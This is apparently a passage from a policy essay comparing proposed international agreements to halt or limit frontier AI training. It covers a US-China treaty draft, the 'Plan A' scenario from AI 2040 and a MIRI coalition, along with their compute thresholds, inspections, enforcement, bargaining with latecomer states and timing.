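| Who decides | A two-member council, by consensus | Governments, by bargaining | An agency certifies national regulators |
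| Terms for later entrants | Monitored chips and technical help, with no promise of a council seat | Data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, with little say | Chips, once the agency has certified the country |
| Treatment of non-parties | No chips, then sanctions, with military force as a last resort | Chips only for licensed customers | No imports of advanced chips |

### A halt run by two governments

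The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that between 50 and 100 models had passed by mid-2025. People could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site for a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and must approve it in writing, and either side can refuse. If Brazil joined, a Brazilian university would need both approvals to train a medium-sized model, and could use only methods on an approved list. The commentary on this article describes a milder rule that requires reporting but not approval, so the drafters may not have decided whether to require approval.

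States have 120 days to find every group of chips above the 16-H100 limit, move it to a declared facility and register it. They must announce any transfer of chips two weeks in advance. Owners keep their chips and can still use them remotely.

An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China. The council appoints the director of a technical body that does the daily work, and each council member can veto that body's decisions. The council can amend the treaty by itself. Other member states may suggest changes, which the council doesn't have to adopt, and may attend a review conference every three years.

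Scher and colleagues want few states to control amendments so that the rules can adapt quickly. An AI treaty would need frequent changes to keep up with better algorithms. They point out that the parties to the NPT have never amended it. If every council member had to approve a change, and each independently approved 90% of proposals, a council of two would pass 81% of them, a council of five 59%, and a council of ten only 35%.

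Even two members can deadlock, because any lasting change to the threshold needs both governments' approval. This stops either government from weakening the threshold alone, but it also lets either one block a stricter threshold. If a discovery made training seven times cheaper, the director could lower the threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

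Surprise inspections need the council's approval, so the consensus rule also apparently lets either founder block one on its own territory, which other members cannot do. Each founder would still have its own intelligence services, and the technical body must share everything it learns with both founders.

**Enforcement.** Members can normally buy chips from one another, but the council must approve any sale of chipmaking machines, because a state might join, build a chip industry and then leave. Members would normally sell neither to non-parties. If a state appears to be working towards superintelligence, members can impose sanctions, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The member that acts must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will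 stop, and it may not annex territory. The council reviews the action afterwards.

These "protective actions" may also target non-parties. Scher and colleagues base them on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which they think may justify pre-emptive strikes against AI projects. Many governments would dispute that reading, since the Charter provides for self-defence after an armed attack. Only members promise not to retaliate for a justified strike, so a strike on a nuclear-armed non-party could start the kind of war that the treaty's supporters hope to avoid.

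A member must give a year's notice before leaving and, during that year, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. Either founder seems unlikely to comply, since a government that leaves in order to race would want to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the NPT and accepted the sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that let each founder shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

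### Keeping outsiders from catching up

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China halted, another developer might catch up in a couple of years. A post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team lists other ways non-parties could weaken the agreement. A few leading researchers might move to a country without restrictions. A member might secretly send its forbidden research abroad. Companies in member states would lose business to less careful foreign rivals and lobby their governments to leave.

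Monitoring non-parties also costs money, and this burden is heaviest for small members with little intelligence capacity of their own. The team therefore wants the founders to pay for most of the early monitoring, when the number of states outside the agreement is highest. Poorer countries would get technical assistance, and all members could use the coalition's computing centres for approved purposes. States that stayed out would lose access to chips and face import bans on their AI services. Members could also arrest researchers from those states who had broken the research ban abroad.

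The team argues that such a coalition can work without every state, since outsiders couldn't make advanced chips and their existing ones would wear out. That is persuasive about hardware, but better algorithms could offset the loss. If an outsider's chip stock shrank by 20% a year, its methods would need to become only 25% more efficient each year to compensate. The most sceptical estimate of algorithmic progress is higher, at about 30% a year. But that estimate reflects open research by thousands of people, and a few isolated laboratories would probably progress more slowly. The coalition would therefore depend on its research ban as well as its chip controls.

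Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all this at once. They describe a path that starts with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The United States and China would then set up secure channels, tell each other about large training runs in advance, and make confidential yearly disclosures about their most dangerous systems. They would negotiate limits only after that. By the end of 2026, the two countries had agreed on an incident channel and little else from the first two stages.

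### A deal that lets others catch up

In *AI 2040*, several alarming AI releases persuade an unusually wise American president that the United States can't regulate its own companies while racing China. China accepts the president's offer of a joint regime, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. The two governments move nearly all AI chips to data centres that both can audit.

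The halt is temporary. According to Astral Codex Ten, companies start training more capable models again in the early 2030s, under a ceiling that both governments raise together. Everyone can use the results. In the mid-2030s, the two governments stop at AI that is about as capable as the most gifted humans. They use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, and superintelligence follows in 2040. In a discussion of the scenario, one of its authors said that Plan S, a much longer halt that *AI 2040* sketches as an alternative, might be better.

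Alexander argues against waiting longer on diplomatic grounds, because agreements between rivals tend not to last. He cites New START and the Iran nuclear deal, the latter of which by his count barely lasted two years. The founders therefore need to achieve what they want within a decade or two.

Other countries join Plan A as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems, and a share of the wealth. He considers this generous because no other country can do much with AI by itself. But the plan's requirement to publish research would help bring several more countries close to the frontier by 2035, when they could do a lot with AI on their own.

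The AI Futures Project accepts this because it wants to keep a few companies or governments from gaining control over everyone else. This lets Plan A offer latecomers more than the halt does. A country with ambitious developers could join Plan A and let them build new models, whereas under the halt they could only run old models or train small ones. The drawback is that more countries would be ready to race if Plan A collapsed.

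**Undoing the deal.** Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A as a way of "keeping the whole thing reversible". The United States and China could each destroy the other's computing power, at the risk of losing their own. *AI 2040* calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine. In one version, China puts data centres in Canada and the United States puts some in Mongolia, where the rival can reach them more easily. If either side cheats, the other can destroy the hardware before the cheater gains a decisive lead.

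Destroying hardware would undo only some of the changes, because researchers everywhere would still know the published methods. Whoever rebuilt first could train better models with fewer chips than anyone could have before the deal. Friedman raises the more immediate problem that data centres in foreign countries, unlike nuclear submarines, can't survive a first strike, so during a false alarm each side might want to strike before losing its own.

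### Who settles a disagreement?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a post on LessWrong, objects that Plan A says a lot about how governments would watch each other's computers but almost nothing about how they would decide what to allow. The post quotes an episode set in 2031 in which a Chinese company discovers a promising way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees that both countries will ban it. More generally, Plan A bans a practice everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

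The critic argues that states sign agreements to get a better way of settling disputes than shouting at each other. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, accept a formal procedure so that the stronger country doesn't always win. Plan A has no such procedure, so its only formal threat is to wreck the other side's economy. A Chinese official might worry that an unstable American president would carry out that threat. An American official might worry that China, if its economy depended less on AI chips, could gain by destroying everyone's chips.

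A Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author thought that even public research and mutual vulnerability, with governments improvising a response to each dispute, would be a great improvement on the present. That is a fair defence of Plan A as a goal, but it doesn't answer the critic's point that governments might refuse to sign something so incomplete.

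A default rule would fill part of the gap. The treaty text by Scher and colleagues allows only approved methods for medium-sized runs, so developers can't use a new method for those runs if the governments disagree about it. Plan A could adopt the same rule. The country that expected to discover more new methods would object, but both countries would know what would happen if their presidents couldn't agree.

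Voting rules become harder to settle as more members join. If the United States and China are the only voters, they can deadlock. If they add a third voter to break ties, one of them will suspect that it favours the other. And if votes depend on bargaining power, members will have a reason to reopen the rules whenever they build a new data centre.

### The price of a latecomer

A state's terms for joining depend on how well it could do outside. Suppose that building frontier AI alone would be worth 100 to a state and would do 80 of harm to the members. The state succeeds with probability p. If it stays out, the members' sanctions and refusal to sell chips cost it s. It will join for any offer worth at least

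100p − s,

while the members will pay at most 80p to stop its project.

| Position of the state | Chance of success outside (p) | Cost of exclusion (s) | Least it will accept | Most the members will pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on imported chips | 10% | 20 | Nothing | 8 |
| Makes some of its own | 30% | 10 | 20 | 24 |
| Close to the frontier | 60% | 5 | 55 | 48 |

At first the state joins without being offered anything, since it would lose 10 by staying out. As its capability grows, it has more to give up by joining and needs the members' chips less, so the members must offer it more. By the last row, there is no deal both sides would accept.

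Fear of harm can keep a deal possible. If the members expected 200 of harm from a successful project, they would pay up to 120 in the last row, more than twice the 55 the state would require. But five such states would cost at least 275 in total. It would help more if the state itself became worried. If it valued success at 50 instead of 100, it would accept 25.

A state that expects its AI capabilities to improve has a reason to wait for better terms. The members could set a deadline for qualifying as a frontier state, as the NPT did by recognising as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. A deadline keeps members from having to offer more to states that wait, but a state close to qualifying may rush to meet it.

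A promise of money is also hard to enforce. If the members agreed to pay the state in the middle row a total of 22 in yearly instalments for closing its laboratories, they could stop paying once its skills had faded and its chance of success was back at 10%. In Stafford and Trager's model, sharing technology solves this problem because it keeps the state able to race again.

In the example, however, too much technology would move the state into the last row, where it could demand 55. The members would have to share just enough to keep it in its current row, and that amount would be hard to judge. They could offer chips that run finished models well but are connected too slowly for large training runs. The state would gain useful services without coming closer to building its own frontier model. But it would have less power to make the members keep their word, which was the reason for sharing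 technology.

Besides chips, the founders could offer a later entrant military protection or a vote on the agreement's rules. Protection may matter more than chips to a state that wants AI mainly because it fears a neighbour. But the United States and China protect different countries, and some of those countries fear one of the two founders. A vote could reassure a state that doubts the founders' other promises, because they can't easily take it back. Each additional veto makes the rules harder to change. A vote without a veto would be easier for the founders to accept, but it would protect the newcomer's interests less.

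Scher and colleagues leave the council's future membership to negotiation and expect states with unusual power over AI to have the best claim to a seat. That is realistic, but it encourages an ambitious government to seek a seat by building a larger AI industry. Fixed conditions for membership, such as years of good compliance, would reward restraint instead.

### Countries in the middle

Countries outside the two leading states disagree about whether they can compete. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) predicts that AI will remain a contest between those two. It cites a projection that the EU's planned gigafactories and France's own projects will together provide perhaps 2% of the world's computing power in 2027.

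Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful. Their *Blueprint for multinational AI development* concludes that if Europe and other "bridge powers" pooled their existing and planned computing power, they would probably have enough for frontier models in the next few years, though keeping up after that would take much more investment. They also suggest that these countries could "call home" leading researchers, and that data would be a smaller obstacle because most of what frontier developers use is already public.

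Both assessments could be right. Two per cent of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 would be about 440,000 H100-equivalents. Governments would never give all of these chips to one joint project, but if they did, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a week, or 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over two months. That is enough to build a frontier model by today's standards, but it would leave little computing power for the experiments a leading company also has to run and the customers it has to serve.

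Countries would also have more bargaining power if they pooled their efforts. Suppose eight countries each have a 5% chance of succeeding alone and would each lose 20 by exclusion, so none of them can ask for anything. Suppose that together they would have a 40% chance of a success worth 100 to the group, and would lose only 20 as a group by exclusion because they could trade with one another. They could then ask for 20, which is the expected gain of 40 minus the loss of 20. A joint project might therefore be worthwhile even if its members intended to trade it for a council seat. The risk is that the founders refuse and the project becomes a third competitor.

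Supplier states have bargaining power even if they don't join the AI race. The MIRI Technical Governance Team names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key countries for its coalition, since the founders couldn't control chips without them. Taiwan's status is a problem, because China claims the island and would be unlikely to accept it as an equal party. Scher and colleagues suggest following nuclear practice, in which Taiwan admits international inspectors and treats itself as bound by the NPT without being a member. Taiwan would then take on the agreement's obligations without a formal vote, even though its factories make most of the chips.

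The strongest objection from other countries is that the United States and China would make rules for everybody. Under the halt, both could amend the treaty without the other members' consent, inspect other countries' training runs and see all the information the technical body collects. Friedman makes a similar complaint about Plan A, which he thinks treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places for data centres rather than as sovereign countries.

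Supporters of a small council can reply that the founders would give up the most. The NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons, but under the halt the United States and China would accept the same training limits as everyone else. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would surrender its lead. A country with no frontier developer would give up much less, and would be safer if the warnings about superintelligence are correct. It may therefore be better off without a vote if giving it one would make the treaty fail.

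But the founders also need willing partners to find small groups of chips. Satellites can find a site with 100,000 chips, while finding 20 chips in an office requires local police, tax records and cooperative sellers. A government that had no part in making the rules might search less carefully. The draft lets the council invite other members to join its discussions but doesn't give them a vote. It could go further and let all members vote on budgets, admissions and how to share benefits, while a smaller group kept control of urgent changes to the compute threshold.

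### Early or late

An agreement signed early needs fewer states, but the leading governments may see little reason to sign. They may be willing later, when AI systems are more frightening, but by then other states will also be able to build them. The table uses invented figures to show how these effects could combine if each additional state had an 80% chance of joining.

| When the founders try | Chance that both are willing | Additional states needed | Chance of a complete agreement |
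|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| In three years | 40% | 2 | 26% |
| In six years | 70% | 6 | 18% |

On these figures, the best time to try for an agreement is in about three years. If each additional state were 95% likely to join, the chance of success would be 36% in three years and 51% in six, so it would be better to wait six. But waiting also gives somebody time to build a catastrophic system before there is any agreement. If the risk of that were 10% a year, trying in three years and trying in six would be about equally good. The best date therefore depends on how likely new states are to join and how soon somebody might build such a system, and nobody can measure either.

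One reason to act early is that a later treaty couldn't undo some developments. Scher and colleagues argue that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive. They also think that large secret government data centres probably don't exist yet, but might once leaders understand the stakes. An early agreement could also bring in future competitors while they still need foreign chips and would accept very little in return for joining.

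One argument for waiting is that states won't sign an early agreement without political will, which Scher and colleagues admit is missing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, begins his list of common criticisms with "America would never do it" and "China would never do it". Public opinion may be moving faster than governments. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Waiting would also give engineers time to finish the verification equipment. And if agreements between rivals last only a decade or two, as Alexander fears, one signed too early might collapse just as the most dangerous systems became possible.

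Interest in a deal depends on the gap between the leaders as well as the date. The Plan A author who answered the LessWrong critic thinks that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want one. If China catches up, it may lose interest while the United States becomes keener. Both would be most interested at the same time if each believed it was about to lose, which could happen when neither can see clearly what the other has built. In that situation, they would also find it hardest to agree on a fair starting point.

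Governments can avoid part of the dilemma by preparing early for limits they adopt later. They could develop inspection equipment, register large data centres and agree on how to count compute before accepting any cap. They could also sign a conditional treaty now, with limits that apply only after specified warning signs, as Wagman proposes. States years from the frontier would find such a treaty easy to join because the limits would not yet restrict them. Some of them would be much closer to the frontier by the time the limits took effect, and the other members would have to give them a reason to stay.
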